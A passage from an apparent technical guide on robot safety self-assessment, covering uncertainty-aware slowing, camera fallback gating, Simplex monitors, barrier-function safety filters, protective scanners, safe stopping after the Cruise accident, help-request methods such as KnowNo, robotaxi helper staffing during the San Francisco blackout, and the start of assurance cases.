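They first trained a simulated quadcopter to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it nearly reached that speed but had fast collisions during training. With the term, its collisions were slower, but a large λ also kept it from reaching the target speed. To check whether the quadcopter was safer only because it flew more slowly, they replaced the deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety. A constant of 100 did, but it made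 the quadcopter much worse at its task. This comparison suggests that the uncertainty estimate made the quadcopter slow down in the right places.

A physical quadcopter with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second also had substantially fewer collisions when it used the uncertainty term, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach its target. With the term, a model car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as it did without it. By the end of training, both versions of the car completed almost 70 percent of their runs without a collision. Kahn and colleagues trained each version only twice, so the 13 percent reduction could easily be due to chance.

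The formula sets no upper limit on speed, so if arriving on time is weighted heavily enough, the planner will choose a high speed despite the collision cost. The formula also fails if all the networks make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that overly optimistic estimates could cause catastrophic failures, while overly pessimistic ones would make the robot always needlessly cautious.

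*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to an off-road vehicle, which covered about 3.3 kilometres at an average of 6.2 metres per second. The vehicle slowed down where its predictions of its own motion were uncertain, for instance between a tree and a large ditch. This uncertainty is easier to learn than the chance of an undetected obstacle, because the vehicle can measure moments later how far its motion differed from the prediction.

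### Walking without the camera

Slowing down may not be enough if the robot keeps acting on wrong information about the ground. A legged robot that uses corrupted images to place its feet can still fall on a staircase at low speed. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to stop using its depth camera when the images become unreliable and to walk by feel instead.

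The training has three main parts:

1. A "teacher" network learns to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the terrain's height. On ordinary terrain, such as slopes and stairs, the software hides the map in 40 percent of runs. The teacher therefore also learns to walk using only measurements of its own body, such as joint positions and rotation.
2. A "student" network learns to copy the teacher's actions, but it has depth-camera images in place of the map.
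3. On ordinary terrain, the software sometimes corrupts the student's images for 0.1 to 5 seconds by blanking them, adding noise or covering parts with rectangles. It hides the teacher's map at the same time, so the student learns to copy a teacher that is walking without it.

The student also predicts a variance for its estimate of the terrain, and a small network uses that variance to compute a gate score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for clean images and 0 for corrupted ones. While the gate is closed, the software replaces all the camera information with zeros. Wang and colleagues made the gate either fully open or fully closed because the controller had learned only with the terrain information all present or all absent.

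A gate with a single threshold can switch rapidly back and forth when the score is near it, and each switch disturbs the robot's walking. Wang and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, and a closed gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. Six successive scores might give:

| Score | Single threshold of 0.5 | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
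| 0.90 | open | open |
| 0.48 | closed | closed |
| 0.55 | open | closed |
| 0.46 | closed | closed |
| 0.60 | open | closed |
| 0.85 | open | open |

The robot switches four times with the single threshold and only twice with the pair. With the pair, though, it may go without its camera for longer than it needs to. The warehouse robot could use the same method to avoid repeatedly speeding up and slowing down as it passes a row of bright windows.

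In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions under strong image corruption, running 100 trials of each on each terrain. One had a teacher that always had its map, so that version never learned the fallback. The other learned the fallback but had no gate or variance estimate.

| Terrain | No fallback | Fallback, no gate or variance | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
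| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning a fallback, which raises the average success rate across the terrains from 0 to 85 percent. The gate and variance estimate together add another 14 points, cutting the failure rate from about 15 percent to 1 percent, so they still seem worth having. A team with limited time should probably work on the fallback first.

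The gate is much less reliable on kinds of corruption it was not trained on. In a separate test, it missed 3 percent of corrupted steps when the corruption was of a familiar kind, but 24 percent when Wang and colleagues used stripes and patches resembling reflections. It closed wrongly on at most about 0.4 percent of clean steps. At 50 steps a second, a rate of 0.4 percent would mean one wrong closure every 5 seconds on average, though these would probably come in bursts.

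They also tested the full system on the physical robot, with six kinds of image corruption, on flat ground and stairs, and at three commanded speeds including standing still. It succeeded in 173 of 180 trials. Five of the seven failures occurred in the ten trials where the robot was moving on stairs with artificial motion blur. The blur mixes each image with earlier ones, so the blurred images may have looked enough like a normal staircase for the gate to stay open. They didn't test the physical robot without the gate, so these trials don't show how much the gate contributed.

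A fallback also has to work where the robot needs it. Wang and colleagues trained theirs only for terrain that a robot can cross without vision, so it would not help a robot about to jump a gap. Similarly, the warehouse robot can't detect an overhanging load without its cameras, so its fallback also has to keep its speed low.

### Switching in time and switching back

Engineers have long used a more general arrangement called the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple controller designed to be safe, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers safely on critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the architecture as separating capability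 from authority. The learned controller may be more capable, but it can control the robot only while the monitor's conditions hold.

PROOF resembles the Simplex arrangement but lacks its main advantage, because PROOF's fallback is part of the same neural network and has not been proved safe. A conventional Simplex fallback is simple enough to analyse. Mariani (2023) notes in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that it can be as basic as taking no action.

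The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. The simple controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can reliably bring the system back under control. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the size of the region that engineers can certify limits how freely the learned controller may act. If the warehouse robot's fallback is to brake, switching 1 metre from an obstacle is too late at full speed, because the robot needs 1.35 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second, it would stop 27 centimetres short of the obstacle.

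Switching back is a separate problem. In the traditional Simplex architecture, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That might suit an aircraft near the end of a test flight, but a warehouse robot would spend the rest of the day moving slowly because of a few seconds of glare. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor returns control once the system is safe and stable. After a perception problem, the monitor should also wait until the images have been good for some time, because a robot that has slowed down is nearly always stable, even if its lens is still dirty.

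### Safety filters

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety filter, which changes a command as little as needed to prevent a collision, works even without an alarm. It can therefore help when the robot's self-assessment misses a danger.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in free space and zero at the edge of an obstacle, or at a chosen safety margin around it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

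rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If h were simply the clearance in metres and α were 0.75 per second, a robot could drive straight at a wall at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, 0.75 from 1 metre and 0.15 from 20 centimetres. It could still drive away from the wall or along it at full speed.

In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), Compton, Olkin and colleagues tested such a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A neural network trained in simulation chose the robot's velocity, and the filter adjusted it based on obstacles detected by lidar, a 3D laser scanner. The filter came from *Layered Safety* (2026), which combines it with a slower predictive planner and reports a better balance of performance and robustness than either gives alone.

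The humanoid walked between the same ten pairs of start and goal positions in three settings. One had solid, simple obstacles like those in its training, another had ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and the last had thin tubes hanging at head height, chosen because they are hard for lidar to detect.

| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Mean time without filter | Mean time with filter |
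|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 trials. It collided six times without the filter and never with it, but the filter made it take 47 percent longer among the ladders and 25 percent longer among the hanging tubes. Only 20 filtered trials involved unfamiliar obstacles, so the true collision rate around them could still be as high as 14 percent. The result is still encouraging for the overhanging load, because the filter treats anything the lidar detects above the ground as solid and doesn't need to recognise it.

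The robot can't avoid what its lidar doesn't detect. Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard in one of their longer trials, because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them.

A filter can also allow for the robot's own uncertainty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BIG-CBF*, add a margin around each obstacle and recompute it at every step, whereas Dixit and colleagues enlarged their boxes by a fixed amount. Leaving out an allowance for inexact motion, the margin in their simulations was:

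margin = closing speed × delay + 2 × standard deviation of the obstacle's position + 0.025 m

The last term allows for movement between updates. If the robot and a forklift approach each other at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the margin is 0.325 metres. Doubling the standard deviation adds another 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues state that the filter's protection depends on the margin being at least as large as the actual error. An obstacle that the robot has not detected gets no margin.

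A filter can also leave a robot safe but stuck. When an obstacle is directly between the robot and its goal, the filter blocks forward motion but does not favour left or right. Li and colleagues therefore added a planner that simulates six manoeuvres twice a second, such as passing on the left, sidestepping to the right or waiting. The planner must normally keep to a manoeuvre for a minimum time and changes only if another is sufficiently better. Like PROOF's two thresholds, these rules prevent rapid switching.

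There were no collisions in 3,600 simulated episodes with eight methods, all of which used the same final filter. With the filter alone, the robot reached the goal in 69 percent of episodes, but in none of those with many stationary obstacles. With BIG-CBF, it reached the goal in 99.8 percent. BIG-CBF's planner also proposed safer commands, so the filter was active in only 9 percent of steps, compared with 63 percent when it worked alone.

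The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the robot's obstacle data and the assumed errors came from a simulator that Li and colleagues had set up. They also ran 120 supervised trials on a small wheeled robot with lidar. BIG-CBF completed all 15 of its trials without a recorded contact, while the filter alone reached the goal in 7 of 15. A version whose planner used a fixed margin instead of the uncertainty estimate also completed all 15, in an average of 11.8 seconds, compared with 13.2 for the full system. Sharing the estimate with the planner helped mainly by reducing how often the filter had to intervene.

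Sometimes no available command satisfies all the constraints. This happened in 1.4 percent of filter calculations for one of the other planners on the physical robot. *Physical AI* therefore lists a fallback for failed calculations among the requirements for a filter, along with up-to-date measurements and justified bounds on their errors.

Learned filters can also block safe actions because they work from a compressed version of the camera image. If a safe and an unsafe situation look the same after compression, the filter can't block the unsafe action without also blocking the safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs set to the same conformal level. The design with the least overlap between safe and unsafe situations blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A better representation can therefore recover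 some of the lost productivity without a looser threshold.

### The protective layer

Li and colleagues ran perception, planning and filtering on one small computer onboard their physical robot, so a fault in that computer could disable the filter when the robot needed it. A protective layer has to be independent of the main software. On the warehouse robot, this layer consists of the safety laser scanner, a safety controller and the brakes.

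The scanner monitors a protective field ahead of the robot and triggers a stop if it detects any object there. At 1.5 metres per second, the field must be at least 1.35 metres long, plus a margin for measurement error. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. The older European standard required only a signal enabling the truck to stop. Assessors now have to examine the whole chain from sensor to brakes, and both person detection and braking must meet performance level d. In the example that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, the speed limit is 0.3 metres per second when person detection is switched off. The standard does not cover people who step sideways into the truck's path, so a compliant truck can still hit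 someone.

A rule this simple can be analysed rigorously. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that a robot obeying certain speed and distance limits will not collide while it is moving, even if its speed measurement is inexact. The controller has to assume the highest speed compatible with the measurement. If the warehouse robot's measured speed of 1.5 metres per second could be 0.1 too low, the required distance rises from 1.35 to 1.49 metres. Nobody has a comparable proof for the camera model.

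Stopping every time someone comes near would be disruptive, so engineers often add a larger warning field in which the robot slows down. According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, this keeps objects from entering the protective field too often. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot arms that slow linearly as a person approaches, from normal speed at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the protective field. With those edges at 3.5 and 1.5 metres, an arm would move at half speed when a person is 2.5 metres away. The safety assessor can easily understand a linear relationship, though a more elaborate curve might save a little time.

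According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers may treat a learned component as not safety-related if a sufficiently independent mechanism takes over its safety requirements. They must show that no single cause could disable both. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that the mechanism must be able to intervene for every way the complex component can fail. Otherwise, the complex component remains partly responsible for safety.

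The warehouse robot does not meet that condition, because its scanner can't take over from the camera model for a load at chest height. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests of a Pepper robot for a public library. The robot's camera detected objects in most cases, but it was not safety-rated, so the assessors did not count this as certified collision avoidance and gave more weight to the bumper. They drove the robot into measuring devices to find out how hard it would hit someone. In its faster remote-controlled mode, the impact exceeded the acceptable force.

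### More cautious, never less

The usual design rule is that self-assessment may make the robot more cautious than the protective layer requires, but never less. For speed:

actual speed = the lowest of the planned speed, the protective layer's limit and the self-assessment's limit

| Scanner | Self-assessment | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, limit 1.5 m/s | Good, limit 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
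| Clear, limit 1.5 m/s | Poor, limit 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Person in warning field, limit 0.75 m/s | Good, limit 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Person in protective field, limit 0 | Good, limit 1.5 m/s | 0 |

If the self-assessment misses a danger, the robot is no less safe than it would be without self-assessment. The engineers can argue that the robot will stop for a person in its path without relying on the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates.

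Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose a similar rule for driverless freight trains. Two detectors look for obstacles, and the system reports one as soon as either detector does. If each missed 5 percent of obstacles and the misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.25 percent. But if each also raised false alarms 2 percent of the time, the pair would do so almost 4 percent of the time. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend that one detector use conventional image processing instead of a neural network, to make the misses as independent as possible.

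The rule is easy to break by accident. Richter and Roy's race car drove 50 percent faster than its safe baseline when its novelty detector found the surroundings familiar. If the baseline was the highest speed the engineers could justify without the detector, then the extra speed was justified only if the detector was right. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests switching from a permissive safety filter to a conservative one whenever the robot's inferences are poor. A missed alarm leaves the robot under the permissive filter, so this arrangement follows the rule only if that filter, or a protective layer beneath it, is already safe enough.

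Slowing down isn't always the more cautious response. A car that stops for a false alarm may be hit from behind, and a warehouse robot that brakes hard may drop its bins. Engineers have to check that each cautious response is safer where the robot will use it, and slowing down gradually is often the better choice.

Following the rule reduces productivity, partly through false alarms. A 60-metre aisle takes the warehouse robot 40 seconds at full speed. If false alarms slow it to 0.5 metres per second for a tenth of that distance, the trip takes 48 seconds, or 20 percent longer, not counting the time it takes to speed up again. If they affect only 2 percent of the distance, the trip takes 4 percent longer.

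The protective layer also has to allow for the worst case all the time. Kidman notes that long protective fields force vehicles to keep further apart and to slow or stop more often for people nearby. Similarly, *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) notes that warehouse robots may comply with the standard but slow down for people who are too far away to be in danger. Under the rule, a very confident camera model can't shorten these distances. For the warehouse robot to drive at 2 metres per second, its protective field would have to be at least 2.13 metres long, no matter how good the self-assessment was.

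The rule slows the robot most for hazards that the protective layer doesn't cover. If nobody can rely on the camera model to detect overhanging loads, then read strictly, the rule would require the robot to drive slowly enough for a collision with one to be tolerable, even in perfect light. At 0.5 metres per second, every trip down the aisle would take two minutes. It would probably be cheaper to keep the racks tidy, fit barriers that stop loads from sliding out, or add a safety-certified 3D camera, if an assessor accepted the camera's performance level for this hazard.

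## Stopping and asking a person for help

When slowing down is not enough, a robot can stop and wait for someone to help. A stationary robot can't run into anyone, so this is often the right response. But the robot may be blocking something, or something may run into it. Helping it also takes up a person's time, and when many robots stop for the same reason, there may not be enough people to help them.

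### When standing still is safe

A safe state is one in which the robot poses an acceptably low risk. The road-vehicle term is "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Smith has been calling for a minimum standard, and argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably should not count as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

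Warehouses have their own bad places to stop:

| Place | Danger while the robot stands there | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | The robot rolls away if its brakes don't hold | Brakes that engage when the power fails |
| Fire exit | People can't get out | A zone on the map where the robot must not wait |
| Forklift lane | A forklift comes round a corner and hits it | Warning lights and a marked refuge nearby |
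| Under a moving load | A crane lowers the load onto it | A signal that keeps the robot out while the crane moves |

On a 5 percent slope, a robot with no working brakes would reach 1.5 metres per second after rolling about 2.3 metres, ignoring friction. Cutting power to the motors is therefore safe on a ramp only if something else holds the wheels.

The robot can avoid much of this trouble by checking its self-assessment before it enters such a place. If a lens is already dirty, it should stop short of the fire exit instead of halfway across it. When it has to stop anyway, its software could choose where like this:

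1. If a collision is about to happen, brake at once.
2. If the robot may have touched someone, or has lost track of a person close by, stay still until somebody has checked around and underneath it.
3. Otherwise, look up the current position on the map. If standing there is acceptable, stop.
4. If it isn't, find the nearest acceptable place. Go there slowly if the robot can arrive before the danger does and its working sensors cover the whole route.
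5. If it can't get there safely, stop, switch on the warning lights and alert people nearby.

Suppose the warehouse robot's lens gets dirty while the robot is in front of a fire exit, 3 metres from a free bay. At 0.3 metres per second, it needs 10 seconds to reach the bay. The safety scanner still covers the floor, and at that speed the robot has only 7 joules of kinetic energy, so moving is probably better than staying. If a crane were about to bring a load overhead in 8 seconds, the robot would not get out in time, and stopping the crane with a signal would be safer. If the robot has lost its position estimate, the third step fails because the robot can't tell which part of the map it is in, so it has to stop and call someone.

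Cruise (2024), which operated driverless taxis in San Francisco, used a simpler scheme that sorted faults into five levels by how well the car could still drive. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the second, it completed its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returned for repair. At the third, it pulled over at the roadside. At the fourth, with only its backup driving system left, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. At the worst level, it stopped quickly in its lane. The scheme sensibly matches the stop to the car's remaining abilities, but it doesn't determine whether moving is safe for the people around the car. Cruise's software made that decision separately after a collision, and made the wrong one in October 2023.

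### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 30 kilometres an hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later, with her underneath. After about a twentieth of a second, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

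The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident for Cruise and found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to it. The second movement came from two pieces of wrong information. The software used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a collision at the side of the car. It therefore commanded the car to pull over into the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but the map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping point.

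Cruise's software had a precaution against classification errors. When choosing a response to a collision, it treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so its failure to classify the woman did not matter. It had no similar precaution for uncertainty about her position, even though the car had tracked her only intermittently for nearly two seconds. The intermittent tracking would have been a good reason to distrust the "side collision" result and stay still.

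The car's safeguards eventually limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the movement, and one wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a driving fault and stopped the car. It never identified a person underneath, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Koopman notes that the car might have continued for up to 30 metres without the wheel fault.

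Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until its software has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Koopman also suggests that the company's designers may have been encouraged to make its cars clear the road quickly because it had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

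Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the car in the accident would have stayed where it was if it had been running the corrected version. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2023), a car that moves after a crash could cause further injury or another crash. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the accident, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem in time.

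Engineers need to analyse a fallback for hazards as carefully as they analyse normal driving, because even a response meant to be cautious, such as pulling over, can be dangerous. They could take each piece of information that the fallback depends on and ask what happens if it is wrong but looks correct. For the Cruise car, considering a report of a "side collision" when the person is in front would quickly lead them to ask whether she could be under the car when it moves.

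The evidence that a fallback is safe also needs its own check. A warehouse robot whose bumper has touched something should not drive to a parking bay just because its scanner shows a clear floor ahead, since the scanner can't detect a foot caught under the chassis. The robot should stay still until someone has looked. Moving a few metres out of a fire exit is much easier to justify if the robot stopped because of a dirty lens and hasn't touched anything.

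### A robot that asks when it has more than one answer

A robot also has to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method to make this decision for robots that use a large language model to plan from written instructions. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

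In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each label. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal bowl and very little to the rest. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probabilities might be 0.93 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

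To set the threshold, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 practice situations. The target is how often the correct option should stay in the set, for example 85 percent of the time. For jobs with several steps, they calibrated over whole jobs, using the lowest probability that the correct option received at any step.

KnowNo was tested on two physical robots. One was an arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. The other was a mobile robot with an arm in an office kitchen.

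| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |
| Task completed with no help allowed | 38% | 51% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in sorting and raised it by half in the kitchen. But the kitchen robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks against a target of 85 percent, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. It also assumes the text given to the model describes the objects correctly. If the warehouse robot's camera model missed an overhanging load, the load would be missing from the text and therefore from every option.

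Asking for help in 92 percent of trials is a lot, though the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. In the sorting task, a simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked more often, at 72 percent of steps. The method makes up for a worse model by asking people for more help. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks without the physical robot, the method still met the target for correct plans, but it needed help 86 percent of the time.

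The remaining failures are not equally serious. When the correct option is missing, the person can halt the robot if several wrong options remain, but if only one remains, the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits only the total of these two kinds of failure, so a safety team should count them separately. The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, which is hard when they are looking at the same glare-filled camera image the model received. For the warehouse robot, sending someone to the aisle may be better.

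### Asking during continuous motion

Some networks turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion, without a short list of actions to choose from. Their errors tend to build up gradually as the arm drifts off target. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small second network to detect when a robot controlled this way needs help. It takes as input several uncertainty measures for each part of the planned motion, in order, instead of combining them into one number.

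They tested it on recordings from a physical arm in a toy kitchen. An annotator had marked each step at which the robot's action did not contribute to the task. On familiar scenes, the trained network agreed with these labels 89 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a conformal threshold on entropy. The two methods found about the same share of the steps that needed help, 78 percent for the network and 82 percent for the threshold, which was within its target miss rate of 20 percent. The threshold agreed with the labels less often because it made more needless requests. Only 32 percent of the steps it flagged needed help, compared with 80 percent for the network.

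Labelling every step takes a lot of work, but when Karli and colleagues trained a version using only whether each run had succeeded, it found just 19 percent of the steps that needed help. The accuracy of the version trained on detailed labels fell from 89 to 76 percent when they moved the objects or added unfamiliar ones. A help trigger can therefore fail under distribution shift, when the robot most needs it.

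In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that stores demonstrations and uses a network to predict how far its next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, the robot asks a person for help. The researchers set this threshold based on the result of the whole task. Changing the threshold changes what the robot does next, as changing the margin did in Dixit and colleagues' work, so they run the practice tasks again with each candidate threshold and count the failures.

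A candidate threshold passes only if it leads to so few failures in practice tasks that the result would be unlikely if its true failure rate were the maximum acceptable. Suppose that maximum is 20 percent, there are 100 practice tasks, and the engineers accept a 5 percent chance of approving a bad threshold. A single candidate could then pass with up to 13 failures. With ten candidates, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter test, and the limit drops to 9 failures. Of the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one that makes the robot ask for help least often.

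In simulation, the method met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of network and task set. But the robots asked for help often, at 21 to 49 percent of decision points depending on the network, averaged over tasks. For the network that asked most, the success rate rose only from 63 to 72 percent. Asking equally often at random moments gave 66 percent, so the choice of moment mattered, but 9 points is a small gain for help with nearly half of all decisions. A person giving that much help would almost be operating the robot manually. The helper in these simulations was another trained network, which, unlike a person, was always available and did not tire.

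The method can reduce this burden over time by adding the expert's corrections to the robot's memory. Over successive rounds, the robots succeeded more often and asked for help less. Each update changes the robot's behaviour, so the engineers need fresh practice tasks to recalibrate the threshold. The method improves on KnowNo, which calibrates the choice of action but doesn't count failures in carrying it out. All three methods still assume the helper is free whenever a robot asks.

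### The San Francisco blackout

That assumption failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. On the Saturday of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and confirmation requests rose sharply. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on already overloaded streets.

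The company then paused the service. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its post does not give the number of requests or staff, or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how close the system had come to its limit before.

Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis appeared to be blocking others, so staff would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Smith also says that the cars may have rejected the staff's suggestions, or that a power cut could take down the wireless link altogether. These are guesses, but a company should be able to say before an emergency whether its system has these problems.

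Waymo's main technical change was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for first responders. Similar disruption continued in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide rules for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that Waymo cars caused traffic backups during flooding in November. The company agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before the next storm, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Suspending service in advance is crude, but it means the cars don't have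 to find somewhere to stop in a flooded street.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of helpers busy at any time is:

busy helpers = robots × requests per robot per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 100 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a person two minutes, about 3.3 people are busy on average, rising to about 67 if each robot asks 20 times an hour.

Staffing for the average workload isn't enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. For an ordinary day, a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying call lengths, gives an average wait of about two minutes with four helpers. Adding a fifth cuts the wait to 24 seconds, and adding a sixth cuts it to 7 seconds.

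Robots that stop and ask a person for help make almost no progress in an emergency if they all need help at once. If five people support 100 robots and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 150 requests an hour, so each robot gets an answer every 40 minutes. A robot that would make 20 requests an hour if it never had to wait drives for only one minute between requests. In each 40-minute cycle, it would spend that one minute driving, two minutes being helped and 37 minutes waiting. On average, only two or three of the 100 robots would be moving.

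Planning for the average rate of help requests can leave a company with too few people to respond, because robots often need help at the same time. Low sun through one skylight, for example, can make a whole warehouse fleet uncertain at once. It can also make all the robots miss the same danger.

Hiring 67 people would solve the problem, but more than 60 of them would have nothing to do on most days. Sharing staff between cities costs less, and it works if only one city has an emergency at a time. Sorting the requests also helps, so that a robot blocking a fire exit or three other robots gets an answer before one waiting in an empty bay.

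Setting a time limit costs much less. The robot takes a default action if nobody answers within, for example, 30 seconds. With five helpers and 2,000 requests an hour, at least 92 percent of requests would end that way. The default would effectively be the robot's normal behaviour in an emergency, so it has to be safe without anyone's confirmation. Continuing to wait would be easy to defend as the default for one robot, but it would leave the street blocked. If a traffic light is out, treating the junction as a four-way stop may be good enough, provided the car has clear evidence that the way is free. After a possible collision with a person, there should be no time limit, and the robot should stay still until somebody has checked.

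Sharing knowledge across the fleet reduces requests for help. If staff have confirmed that the power is out in one district, the next hundred cars don't each need to request help at dark traffic lights. Cutting requests from 20 an hour per robot to two would reduce the number of busy helpers from 67 to about seven. Waymo chose this remedy, and it seems to offer the most benefit for the effort of the three.

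If a message sent to every robot is wrong, it can mislead all of them at once. Even a correct message can miss local exceptions. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated those as ordinary four-way stops would be wrong. Each robot should therefore use the message only for the question it answers, and should still check its own surroundings and ask about anything else. A warehouse could also use a shared message when the loading doors open on a sunny evening, telling all 20 robots to slow down near the doors and sending one person to close the blinds.

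## Writing the assurance case

Once engineers have calibrated the warehouse robot's alarm, chosen its fallbacks and fitted a safety scanner, they have to convince someone else that the combination is safe enough. They do this in the assurance case, which links claims about the robot to evidence. Writing it tends to expose gaps, because a claim has to hold for every unsafe condition on the list, including those the engineers never tested.

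### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the robot stops for people in its path". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as the results of a braking test. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. A braking test on a dry floor supports the claim only if the floor stays dry in use, or if the engineers have allowed for the longer stopping distance on a wet one.

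Many industries draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals. A parallelogram under a goal contains the strategy for dividing it into smaller goals, and circles at the bottom contain the evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Boxes and ovals at the side hold the context and the assumptions. One branch for the warehouse robot might contain:

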